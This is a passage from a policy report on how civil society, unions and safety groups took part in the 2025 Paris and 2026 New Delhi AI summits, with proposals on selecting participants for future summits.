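Komaitis also wrote that the final statement was the product of "government-only input". Governments probably did negotiate the wording alone, but the statement included some of the subjects that outsiders had raised.

The text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025) sets out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy and safe systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the signatories also agreed to launch a platform for public interest AI, do more about AI's environmental impact, and create a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

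Jobs and the environment had been prominent in both consultations, and Bletchley had largely left them to other bodies. But France's own plans also included both topics, and work was one of the five themes from the start. The consultations may have strengthened a commitment that France would have made anyway.

The more demanding requests were less successful. The actions that CSIS lists include neither a report card on companies' promises nor mandatory efficiency standards. Many participants in the citizens' consultation wanted to limit AI to certain sectors, but this is not among the six priorities. The first priority is wider access, which participants had disagreed about paying for. However, they were discussing free tools for individuals, while governments also had gaps between countries in mind.

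The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A spokesperson for British Prime Minister Keir Starmer said only that his government would sign initiatives in the national interest.

### Complaints from rights groups and unions

On 5 February, before the summit opened, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) published a call by more than 40 organisations. By the middle of the month, more than 80 had signed. The signatories thought the public consultation had shown the value of involving civil society, but complained that organisers usually listen only after making their decisions.

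Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance* asked for three changes: open and transparent selection, a duty to respond to contributions, and funding for groups that cannot afford to take part. These requests were much more practical than the open letter before Bletchley, whose signatories had asked for an equal seat without proposing how to fill it. The paper's signatories were also unusually mixed. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the earlier letter, signed alongside AlgorithmWatch, the Nigerian group Paradigm Initiative and a co-founder of PauseIA, which wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

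Amnesty International (2025) called the role of civil society and human rights activists in the main programme "wholly inadequate". Damini Satija, who had also criticised Bletchley, said the organisers had not supported activists and community representatives who needed visas to enter France. Visas are a serious obstacle because a group in Nairobi or Manila can be invited and still miss the summit if its members cannot get them, and no host can count that group as excluded.

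Access Now, which attended the Paris summit, regretted in *AI Action Summit* that the organisers had invited only a few civil society groups, especially from the Global Majority, and had given the platform to technology companies. The Paraguayan group TEDIC reported in its own *AI Action Summit* that the African Union was prominent but Latin America was largely absent, and that large technology companies dominated the few panels on social and ethical questions.

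None of these groups published a count. Their word "few" seems to conflict with the figure of 500 organisations at the preparatory meetings, but both could be true if most of those organisations took part only before the summit. EDRi also implied that few attended when it reported from Paris that the participants included "(some) civil society representatives".

The complaints about influence are better supported. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* (2025) concluded that the event had paid lip service to human rights while governments moved towards deregulation. Companies had reason to be pleased with these outcomes,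 but they did not necessarily bring them about at the summit, since governments on both sides of the Atlantic were already competing for investment before it began.

Trade unions were active both inside and outside the summit. Manzi spoke at the official event, while other critics held a "counter-summit" to draw attention to the harm AI could do at work and in schools, as VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reported.

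### Complaints from AI safety groups

People worried about catastrophic risks had been comparatively well placed at Bletchley but lost the most in Paris. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". The *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition had appeared the month before, was presented in a back room, and organisations presented their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

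The companies had promised at Seoul to present their frameworks in Paris, but the host gave those frameworks little attention. The signatories of the final statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did no more than "note" the voluntary commitments, according to extracts published by AI for Less Suffering. The Future of Life Institute, which had been a guest at both earlier summits, urged countries not to sign, CSIS reported.

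Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* argued that governments had made safety an afterthought just as the heads of leading laboratories were predicting radical advances.

Some people welcomed the change. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argued that politicians had adopted the vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction and afraid to dismiss them. That may describe some politicians' motives, but their motives don't change how serious the risk is.

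Rights groups did not gain the agenda space that safety groups lost in Paris. RUSI's commentary described discussion of current harms as "notably muted" too, which matches Access Now's and TEDIC's accounts. In 2023, many people had thought the two camps were competing for space on the agenda. In Paris, most of that space went to investment and innovation, so it is not surprising that a campaigner for a pause and critics of biased algorithms signed the same call.

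### The French organisers' case

The organisers made most of their case in advance. In their press kit, they called the summit "unprecedented in its inclusiveness" and cited the 700 participants in the working groups and the 800 companies and civil society organisations they had consulted. The claim is fair as to numbers, since neither Bletchley nor Seoul came close. But the scale of participation does not resolve Amnesty's complaint about visas or Komaitis's about the closed second day, and the French do not seem to have replied to either in detail.

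The organisers openly disagreed with their critics about safety. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, kept safety as part of one of its five themes, and said beforehand that there was currently no evidence of AI escaping human control. In her opening speech, quoted in China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), she called for a move "from science fiction to the real world" of applications. A host can reasonably choose to hold a summit on jobs and public services, but her point about current evidence did not address the safety groups' main worry, which was future systems. Participants in Bletchley's roundtable on loss of control had said they could not rule it out.

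Some civil society guests sided with the French. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who had also praised Bletchley, told Axios that "the right people are here" (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). Linda Griffin of Mozilla credited the hosts with "broadening the tent". According to Computer Weekly, she especially liked the fringe events, where people could express their anger about the concentration of the AI market more freely than anywhere else she knew. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped Paris had set "the floor and not the ceiling" for civil society's participation.

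### Whether more people meant more influence

Outsiders gained most at the lower levels of participation. Far more of them attended, union leaders could speak, and hundreds of people worked on the agenda for months. There is no good evidence that any of them helped negotiate the final statement, and only governments agreed to it.

Civil society's clearest gain was probably not in the statement but in Current AI, a foundation Macron launched to fund AI in the public interest, with money and support from governments, philanthropies and companies. Access Now welcomed the foundation because its founders had stressed the voice of civil society, and asked it to fund digital rights groups. But Google and Salesforce are among its "core partners", and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the test would be who sat on its board. A board seat might be more useful to a campaign group than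 a day at the Grand Palais summit, because the board has money to distribute.

Influence also depended heavily on whether a group wanted what the host wanted. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, the heads of AlgorithmWatch, wrote that AI's environmental impact had become a permanent subject of international politics. France had made sustainability one of its aims. AI safety groups had expertise, good connections and a scientific report that governments had commissioned, but they ended up meeting in hotels because France was not interested.

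The smaller, more closed Seoul summit produced commitments that companies were still acting on two years later, though no union or rights group is known to have had a part in them. Paris was more open and heard from thousands of people, but it ended with a statement that the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the most important AI powers, would not sign. Some European officials told CSIS afterwards that they were considering asking for an end to the summits. The civil society groups that had spent months in the Paris working groups got little for their effort, because of decisions made in Washington and London that more seats in Paris would not have changed.

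## New Delhi 2026: mass attendance and the complaint about influence

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one from 16 to 20 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a 100-acre exhibition and convention complex in New Delhi. The AI Impact Summit combined a meeting of governments, a public conference and a trade fair. It was the first in the series held in a Global Majority country, and the first that people could attend without an invitation. Civil society groups still complained of exclusion. Jeni Tennison, whose organisation Connected by Data had helped coordinate the open letter against Bletchley, thought Bletchley had been better in some ways.

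### How India prepared the programme

In June 2025 the Indian government asked the public for ideas and received 645 submissions through MyGov, its website for citizen participation (*Public Consultation*, 2025). IT for Change, an NGO in Bengaluru, sent a paper, and others suggested topics including algorithmic transparency, low-carbon AI and the backlog of court cases. There were fewer contributors than submissions, since at least one person posted the same suggestions twice. It is unclear which ideas officials used.

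The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology then set up seven working groups on themes such as skills, science, safe and trusted AI, and "democratising AI resources". Astha Kapoor and Tim Davies wrote in Deccan Herald that the ministry divided countries among the groups. The chairs also consulted outsiders, including IT for Change, which took part in three consultations. These consultations gave outsiders a real chance to shape the agenda, because the summit's declaration later took note of initiatives under all seven themes.

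Organisations also had from 15 October to 15 November 2025 to propose sessions. The *Call for Proposals* from IndiaAI, the government programme that ran the summit, invited applications from public bodies, companies, universities, professional associations and civil society, and allowed each applicant one proposal. It did not mention trade unions, though a union could presumably have applied as a civil society organisation.

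Successful applicants got a room and a place in the official programme, but had to pay for everything else, including travel, accommodation and interpretation. They could not hold their session entirely online. IndiaAI also looked for a good reputation in the AI field and experience of running similar events. Those are sensible criteria for a conference organiser, but a group of delivery drivers or welfare claimants would struggle to meet them, even though one of the call's stated objectives was the equitable participation of marginalised communities.

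IndiaAI made the final decision on every session and could remove one at any stage. Amnesty International, Tennison and other prominent critics of the summit did not accuse IndiaAI of using that power to silence anyone.

The best analysis of the resulting programme is *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), by the lawyer Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. Gupta examined 793 public events. Government bodies had helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Everyone else organised the remaining quarter, or about 200 events.

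The official total was lower. *AI summit showcases inclusive vision* (2026), a favourable account in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, reported more than 500 sessions and over 3,250 speakers. The two totals probably use different definitions of an event. Gupta also counted organisers rather than speakers, so his count would miss an NGO that spoke on a ministry's panel. His figures are still good evidence of who set the topics. Two hundred events would be far more than civil society and academia had at any earlier summit, but they were a minority of the programme in New Delhi.

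### Who could enter on which day

Entry was free for anyone who registered. Visitors could use the DigiYatra identity app or scan a code at the gates. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said officials "did not restrict the registrations" because they had not expected so many people, according to a report republished by LexisNexis (2026).

But the rules changed during the week. The table draws on Outlook Business's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and Panda's *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19* (2026).

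| Date (February 2026) | Access |
|---|---|
| Monday 16 | Visitors could attend panels. The trade fair, called the Expo, stayed closed before its evening inauguration. |
| Tuesday 17 | The Expo opened to everyone. |
| Wednesday 18 | Delegates had to leave the convention area by 4.30 pm, before Prime Minister Narendra Modi's dinner for state guests and business leaders. The Expo stayed open until 8 pm. |
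| Thursday 19 | Only invited dignitaries, official delegates and accredited media could enter. |
| Friday 20 | Public sessions resumed. |
| Saturday 21 | The organisers added an extra day because of the turnout. |

### What the attendance figures count

Published figures for attendance include 250,000, 300,000 and 600,000. They measure different things, and officials used the lowest of them in at least three ways:

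- It was a forecast. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that the organisers expected more than 250,000 visitors at the Expo.
- It was the number of registrations that Krishnan announced on the first day.
- It was also a count of visitors. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, said "Yesterday, we had about 250,000 people", as Mukesh (2026), in *Over 2.5 Lakh At AI Summit In Delhi On Day 2*, reported.

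Vaishnaw's remark suggests that all those people came in one day, but Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21* reported nearly 250,000 as the total so far. On the Tuesday, he had said that more than 70,000 people had attended, according to Voice&Data's *Vaishnaw apologises for Day 1 chaos at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026), a daily bulletin by an Indian consumer organisation, estimated Tuesday's crowd at nearly 200,000. These figures are consistent if about 70,000 people came on Monday and somewhat under 200,000 on Tuesday, which would make 250,000 roughly the two-day total.

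India also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people took a "Responsible AI Pledge" within 24 hours, New India Samachar reported in its next issue. This figure is easy to confuse with the other three, but people could take the pledge without being at the summit.

The figure of 300,000 began as a count of registrations, which passed that number before the organisers stopped accepting more, according to Outlook Business. In a statement published by New Kerala (2026), Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a former technology minister, then called it "reported attendance" while defending the organisers against complaints about chaos at the venue. Some people who registered presumably did not attend.

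The government's own summary, Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), gives the highest attendance figure, about 600,000 people in person from 16 to 21 February, as well as more than 900,000 views online. At the closing press conference on 20 February, Vaishnaw claimed more than 500,000 visitors to the exhibition, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). The extra day could account for the difference. The government did not explain whether someone who came on three days counted once or three times, so the number of different people may have been much lower.

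*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared the 600,000 with just over 1,000 participants in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. Alanoca and Okolo doubted that such numbers meant much. The comparison is also misleading, because the earlier summits counted invited participants, while New Delhi counted visitors to a trade fair. The number of people admitted on 19 February would be a fairer comparison, but the Indian government does not seem to have published it.

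### The day of the leaders

On 19 February Modi, the French president, the UN secretary-general and heads of technology companies were due to address the opening ceremony, according to a programme from India's Prime Minister's Office (2026). The leaders would then tour the Expo and hold their plenary. The programme mentioned no civil society speaker. Gupta also noted a roundtable for chief executives but no equivalent for labour leaders, human rights defenders or marginalised communities.

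Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, wrote that civil society "was not permitted to attend" that day. The four worked for two organisations that had held a large meeting in New Delhi that week: the Global Network Initiative, which works with companies and NGOs on free expression and privacy, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo recount that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, made the same complaint at a panel the next day. Tennison made a broader complaint in Deccan Herald (2026), writing that "most attendees were entirely excluded" from a programme with no time for dialogue or dissent.

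The organisers' notices largely confirm these accounts. Krishnan announced the restrictions in advance, and an official advisory reproduced by the trading platform Upstox made entry to the convention centre "strictly by invitation". The notices did not define "official delegates", so someone from an NGO could have entered as part of a government's delegation.

The rule applied to everyone without an invitation, not just civil society. Students and company founders also resented the treatment of important guests during the week. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quoted a student who thought the government cared only about impressing technology executives.

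The organisers gave security as the reason for the closure. Security is a good reason to keep hundreds of thousands of visitors away from a building full of heads of government, but it does not explain why the organisers let company heads address the ceremony without offering a similar opportunity to, say, the head of a trade union federation, whom the police could have screened just as easily.

### Has the second day always been closed?

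Deshmukh and colleagues, at the AI Now Institute and two partner organisations, claim that the second day "has consistently been set aside" for governments and industry. The claim could cover only the first three summits, but readers may take it to describe the whole series.

| Summit | What happened on the second day | Fit with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Sunak met selected leaders and AI companies. Ministers held separate talks for governments only. | Good. Amba Kak, one of the essay's authors, was among the few civil society participants. |
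| Seoul | Digital ministers met in person. Company heads had joined the leaders online the day before. | Partial |
| Paris | Heads of state and government held their plenary. A business day took place elsewhere. | Partial |
| New Delhi | The conference continued and the Expo opened to everyone. | None |

The closed day in New Delhi was 19 February, the fourth day of events. IndiaAI's call for proposals dated the summit itself to 19 and 20 February, with other events around it, which would make the closed day the first of two. AI Now helped host a public panel in the official programme on 20 February.

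A weaker version of the claim is accurate. Every host has reserved part of its summit for political leaders, and company heads joined them at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi. Civil society had no comparable access, which matters much more than the day of the week.

### Rights language and Indian rights groups

Gupta also searched the programme for keywords. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries. He called the analysis rough. He published it the day before the summit opened, so it covers what the organisers advertised, not what people said there.

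Some speakers did raise those subjects. The Pioneer reported that Gabriela Ramos, formerly of UNESCO, warned at one official session that AI was emerging in a world already marked by sharp inequalities. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), a participant's account of the week, rejected the criticism that safety had dropped off the agenda. Its author had heard discussions of bias, online safety, inclusion and jobs, and considered these more human concerns than "killer robots".

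The declaration is stronger evidence for the critics. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments twice endorsed "multistakeholder" cooperation and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", but did not mention human rights, civil society or trade unions. The Bletchley Declaration, which critics had considered weak, at least referred to human rights and named civil society among the groups with work to do.

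Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* called engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights concerns "woefully absent from the start". Civil society did take part, through consultations and sessions it organised, but the criticism is much easier to defend as a judgement on how little attention rights received in the main programme.

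Amnesty had in mind a case it documented in 2024, in which an automated system in the state of Telangana had excluded thousands of people from welfare, including help with food, income and housing. Telangana's information technology department organised sessions at the summit, according to Gupta. The people the system had excluded could not propose a session as individuals, because only organisations were eligible.

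Gupta described participation by Indian civil society as "relatively sparse" and linked it to the shrinking space for human rights groups in the country. He gave no number, and his description is hard to check because there is no official list of participating organisations like the one the British published in 2023. Several Indian organisations were active, including IT for Change, CUTS, the Aapti Institute and the Centre for Communication Governance. They mostly do research and policy work, so their activity is compatible with Gupta's narrower point about rights groups.

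If few such groups took part, there could be reasons other than the government's attitude. Price may have kept some away, as Gupta reports that some hotel rooms in Delhi cost as much as $6,000 a night. Groups may also have decided that the week was not worth their time, as Deshmukh and colleagues had suggested when they questioned whether to engage with the summits at all.

### What Global Majority groups gained

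The Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2026) presented the summit as a public moment rather than a closed-room conversation. This was a fair description of four of the five days. Vaishnaw apologised for the crowding on the first day and promised to act on suggestions, which some earlier hosts did not do.

Even critics such as Hickok and colleagues credited India with new openings for researchers and civil society groups from the Global Majority, both in the official programme and around it. Their own convening drew more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. Its main day, 17 February, took place at the Le Méridien hotel, according to the agenda for the Global Network Initiative's *Reinforcements & Learning*.

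IT for Change held its events at the India International Centre, also away from the summit venue. On 18 February it brought together more than 40 civil society organisations, researchers and policy specialists, mostly from the Global South. They tried to agree on economic and ecological conditions that AI development should always meet, not just on uses of AI to ban. IT for Change also organised a closed discussion on public digital infrastructure with the Australian government, so an Indian NGO spoke directly with at least one state that endorsed the declaration that week.

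The panel hosted by AI Now and the Aapti Institute was part of the official programme on the last afternoon and discussed what "openness" in AI should mean. Nelson sat alongside Anne Bouverot, who had led France's preparations for the Paris summit, and Ravneet Kaur, the head of India's competition authority. The journalist Karen Hao described a speech recognition system for the Māori language. Its developers had consulted the community from the beginning and obtained consent to use its data, which is closer to participation by affected people than most of what happens at summits.

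Nelson's view of the summit was mixed. Alanoca and Okolo stress her criticisms that the organisers had barred civil society from the main discussions and chosen dates that clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. They also point out that her panel got the last slot in a distant room. But Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026) reports that she also called the summit's inclusivity "revolutionary", because students, "aunties" and other members of the public could come. Both judgements are reasonable, since she was talking about different parts of the event.

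The Participatory AI Research Symposium dealt most directly with affected communities. It first met alongside the Paris summit, and Kapoor and Davies chaired the 2026 meeting on the sidelines in India. Researchers and practitioners compared evidence on how people could influence AI, from national policy to the use of a single tool. Tennison, who helped organise the symposium, said the participants included campaigners resisting AI and academics who evaluated attempts to involve the public in audits.

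Before the summit, Kapoor and Davies argued that India had useful experience of its own. Its Right to Information Act lets citizens examine what the state does, and in "social audits" communities check how public employment schemes work in practice. They wanted to extend such audits to AI. For the people in Telangana, this was more practical than a seat at a summit, because an audit could examine the system that had cut off their benefits.

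More Global Majority governments took part as well. Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whereas the British guest list for Bletchley included only three, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Nigeria and South Africa are not among the twelve.

Deshmukh and colleagues had warned against assuming that such governments represent everyone in their countries. They argued that many of these states were offering their populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data. Workers in these countries label data and moderate content, and some communities give up land, water and electricity for data centres. A labour ministry could represent those workers, but it might also want the investment that created their jobs.

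### A declaration finished before the doors opened

The declaration attracted far more support than its predecessors. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations had endorsed it by 21 February, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Three more countries followed within days, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The foreign ministry's list now contains 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The common figure of "more than 90 countries" is therefore slightly too high.

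China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign in Paris. India deserves some credit for getting them all to agree, but the text required very little of them and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

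Visitors to Bharat Mandapam had practically no chance of changing the declaration's wording. On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent member governments a draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It is almost identical to the final text, apart from small corrections and the list of endorsers. The draft was marked for restricted distribution, so outside groups were not supposed to see it.

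The draft was already a "revised" version, and outsiders may have influenced an earlier one through the working groups or friendly governments. IT for Change, which published a detailed record of its activities, does not claim to have changed any of the text. The subject of its consultation, "democratising AI resources", did reach the declaration, but in a form that Kapoor and Davies had already criticised. They had argued that democratisation should give people power to decide how AI affects them, and that access alone would reduce people to consumers. Governments adopted the narrower meaning and wrote about affordability and access.

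On the scale of participation, New Delhi did very well on attendance and quite well on speaking. Some civil society groups also had a say in the agenda, but there is no good evidence that any helped draft the declaration, and only governments and intergovernmental organisations could endorse it. Hickok and colleagues attribute this limited influence to separate tracks for governments and everyone else, and want future hosts to bring the tracks together.

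This is also why Tennison viewed Bletchley more favourably. She wrote that it was exclusive but had come closest to bringing the advocates of AI "face-to-face with their critics" and to concrete government commitments that placed real requirements on technology companies. At Bletchley, a few dozen academic and civil society guests had sat in small groups with ministers and executives. Many more such guests could speak in New Delhi, but they spoke mostly to one another.

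Mozilla's experience suggests that influence does not always depend on access to the leaders. Its representative complained that many of the top sessions were "reserved for the few", but was delighted by the progress of open-source AI, which participants at Bletchley had treated as a security risk. The New Delhi Declaration recognised the value of open-source applications "where appropriate". Mozilla had argued for open source at several summits, and India, the 2026 host, wanted cheaper AI for its own reasons. By contrast, groups that wanted limits on facial recognition or automated welfare decisions were asking the Indian government to restrict its own systems.

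## Proposals for deciding who attends

Velasco and colleagues, working with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, proposed lasting rules to replace the hosts' free choice of guests. Their memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, appeared on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and on the preprint site arXiv in January 2026. They thought the first two summits had succeeded, but feared that the series would lose its influence because of competing forums and a widening agenda.

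### Four ways to choose countries

Velasco and colleagues compare four models:

| Model | How it works | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host decides | The host draws up the list, perhaps with the previous and next hosts | Control, speed and an agenda that suits the host | Guests change from one summit to the next, and the choice can look like favouritism |
| Membership by criteria | A set group of countries qualifies, for example through its AI industry or its regulation | Continuity, focused talks, stronger commitment and a clear way for others to join | A few powerful countries may dominate, and fair criteria are hard to define |
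| Core group plus guests | The host adds guest countries to a permanent core | Continuity with some new perspectives | Tension between members and guests |
| Open to all countries | Any country can come, perhaps with rules for regional balance | The widest range of views and the broadest legitimacy | Difficult decisions, weaker results and an agenda that may grow too broad |

All four are models for choosing countries, and even the most open would not entitle any union or charity to a place. Velasco and colleagues discuss non-state participants separately, and suggest that selecting them is somewhat easier because they are the leading AI companies and laboratories, of which there are "only a handful". Elsewhere they call the perspectives of civil society essential, but the only model they offer for including them is the French one.

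### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues recommend combining fixed membership with invited guests. Track 1 would deal with advanced AI (roughly, frontier AI) and issues such as cross-border risks and compatible regulation. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest and its wider effects on society, and would include more countries.

Countries would qualify for Track 1 based on criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulations. The memo names 16 potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. None is in Africa or Latin America, although the memo mentions geographical diversity as a factor. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*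 (2026) had described "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in the work led by Britain, South Korea and France. Criteria based on capability would admit China and India but write much of the existing imbalance into the membership rules.

The leading AI companies would join Track 1 too, as observers if only countries could be members. Civil society has no stated place there.

That omission matters because Track 1 members would choose future hosts, and only they could bid to host. They would also form the steering committee and set the agenda for advanced AI, and they could propose countries for Track 2. The host would set the Track 2 agenda. The memo advises governments to concentrate their political effort on Track 1 if they want to sign a declaration. A rights group in Track 2 could therefore help produce a useful project on public services, but would probably be absent when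 governments negotiated the main text.

Velasco and colleagues defend the division by arguing that no other major forum concentrates on the most capable systems, while countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. They also argue that adding general subjects such as misinformation would bring in many more technology companies and draw the talks into disputes over social media. They concede that critics may find the division artificial. It is especially awkward for employment, since Track 2 would discuss job losses while Track 1 discussed the systems that might cause them.

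In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues, by then a partly different group of 14, renewed the two-track proposal. After Paris and New Delhi, they wanted to ensure that growing public engagement did not come "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance".

### Who wrote the memo

The original memo has 30 authors. Two worked for Google DeepMind, which would presumably qualify for Track 1. Another, Henry de Zoete, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit and was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for Seoul. Several came from non-profit groups, including the Future of Life Institute, the Carnegie Endowment and the French Center for AI Safety. These groups are civil society in the broad sense that hosts use, but the memo gives civil society no stated place in the main track. None of the authors listed an affiliation with a trade union or a general human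 rights organisation.

According to the memo, authorship "does not imply agreement with every recommendation", so it would be unfair to assume that all 30 authors wanted civil society outside Track 1, or that Google DeepMind's employees secured the companies' place. The memo also draws on the experience of organisers of earlier summits, who contributed at a workshop.

Velasco had earlier suggested a more open approach in *The AI Summit Series*, a blog post written before the Paris summit. She argued that inviting both companies and civil society should be one of the summits' defining traits. She proposed that different kinds of participants have equal representation on planning committees and working groups, from the first ideas to the final recommendations, with governments still making the final decisions. The memo kept her focus on advanced AI but dropped equal representation.

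### The case for a share in decisions

In an article published on 17 March 2026, a month after the New Delhi summit, Elonnai Hickok, Shashank Mohan, Jason Pielemeier and Jhalak Kakkar describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They write that the Indian government made room for civil society but set the terms itself rather than negotiating them.

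The proposals cite several problems. Civil society groups cannot plan or raise money far ahead because the summits have no secretariat or open process for choosing hosts. Nobody formally checks whether governments and companies keep their promises, and there is no standard way to turn outside contributions into results. Participation from the Global Majority may also fall when the summit moves to Geneva.

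Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. This is close to the opposite of the Oxford plan by Velasco and colleagues, but both groups want a clear procedure for choosing hosts and a small permanent team to preserve knowledge between summits. They differ mainly over who should be present when governments discuss the most powerful systems.

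The article does not specify how many civil society representatives would take part, who would choose them or what would happen if they disagreed with governments. "Decision-making" could mean commenting on a draft or having a veto. Global Network Initiative's February brief, *From Delhi to Geneva*, is more precise. It asks for working groups, steering committees or advisory groups through which outsiders could help shape the agenda and draft outcomes. The four authors' *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026) asks for similar bodies at the UN. Neither document asks for a vote, so in practice the demand is for the fourth level of participation, helping to draft the text.

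Some governments may reject even that. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 treats countries as the only proper actors in international cooperation on AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Beijing could object on that principle to the companies in Track 1 as well as to civil society. It has been more flexible in practice, since a Chinese developer joined the Seoul commitments.

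### Seats, criteria, money and records

Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover practical details missing from the dispute over tracks, of which reserved seats are the least developed. Before the Paris summit, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, *Civil society*, expected a third of the participants to come from civil society and recommended involving these groups from the preparations onwards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls for guaranteed access to decision-making forums and protection from political retribution, which would matter to a group that criticised its host. Neither proposes a number of seats in the negotiations between governments.

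Giving civil society groups a share of the places at a summit would not guarantee them speaking slots either. Technology companies supplied almost half of the speakers at the 2025 AI for Good, the annual summit of the UN's telecommunications agency, according to Alanoca and Okolo.

Published selection criteria have more support. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (April 2026) reported repeated calls for the next host to be open about how it would select participants. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records that people at a July meeting in Geneva also asked for clearer selection criteria.

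But neither document contains draft criteria, and writing them would reopen the argument about whether Bletchley should have preferred experts or organisations that answer to their members. A host could adopt ECOSOC's rule that organisations must prove they have authority to speak for their members, without copying its delays.

On 6 May 2026, more than 65 people from five regions joined an online workshop that the Swiss government co-hosted. Their most consistent request was for travel funding and help with visas, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Global Network Initiative and its Indian partner set a recent precedent by bringing nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to New Delhi. But funding can make civil society groups dependent on their donors. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* recommends sustained, independent support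 for NGOs but includes "responsible corporate actors" among the funders. A common fund, with someone other than the donors choosing the recipients, would reduce the risk that companies pay only for friendly critics.

The workshop's participants also wanted a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timetable for each, reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. One model they discussed was the traffic-light ratings used to track the UN's regular reviews of countries' human rights records. Velasco and colleagues want progress checks too, but at interim meetings of the core group, where the governments and companies that made the promises would judge their own progress. A public register would help people who never attend a summit. For example, a union in Manila could use it to challenge a company about a promise made in Geneva.

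The Global Network Initiative proposes a similar record of participation, with an archive of written submissions and a summary of how they affected the outcome. Such a summary would have shown which public submissions influenced the New Delhi programme.

These measures mostly help organisations, whereas the Citizens' Track is meant for affected communities themselves. *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) announced a discussion of how to connect local, national and international public deliberation with AI governance. The Global Network Initiative reported that, by July, the track's supporters hoped to back hundreds of community assemblies and create "docking points" through which the assemblies' conclusions could reach the Geneva summit and the UN. The People's Panel in London had no such formal connection. The supporters cannot create one alone, because governments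 would have to agree to receive the conclusions and, ideally, to answer them.

### Whether smaller groups get firmer results

The Oxford plan depends on the claim that large, varied groups find it harder to agree. This is plausible, because each additional government brings interests that the others must accommodate, but the only work Velasco and colleagues cite for it is by Victor, from 2006, before the AI summits. They also cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of success through a clear scope. Every UN member state has since joined that treaty, which shows that an agreement on a narrow subject can have a large membership.

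The summits offer some support for the claim. The agreement on testing at Bletchley and the company commitments at Seoul came from smaller meetings than Paris or New Delhi, and were more specific than the declaration from either later summit. However, the summits' subject also changed as they grew, as did the governments in Washington and London. The specific promises also came from companies, which could have made them at a larger event or, like Zhipu AI at Seoul, without being official guests.

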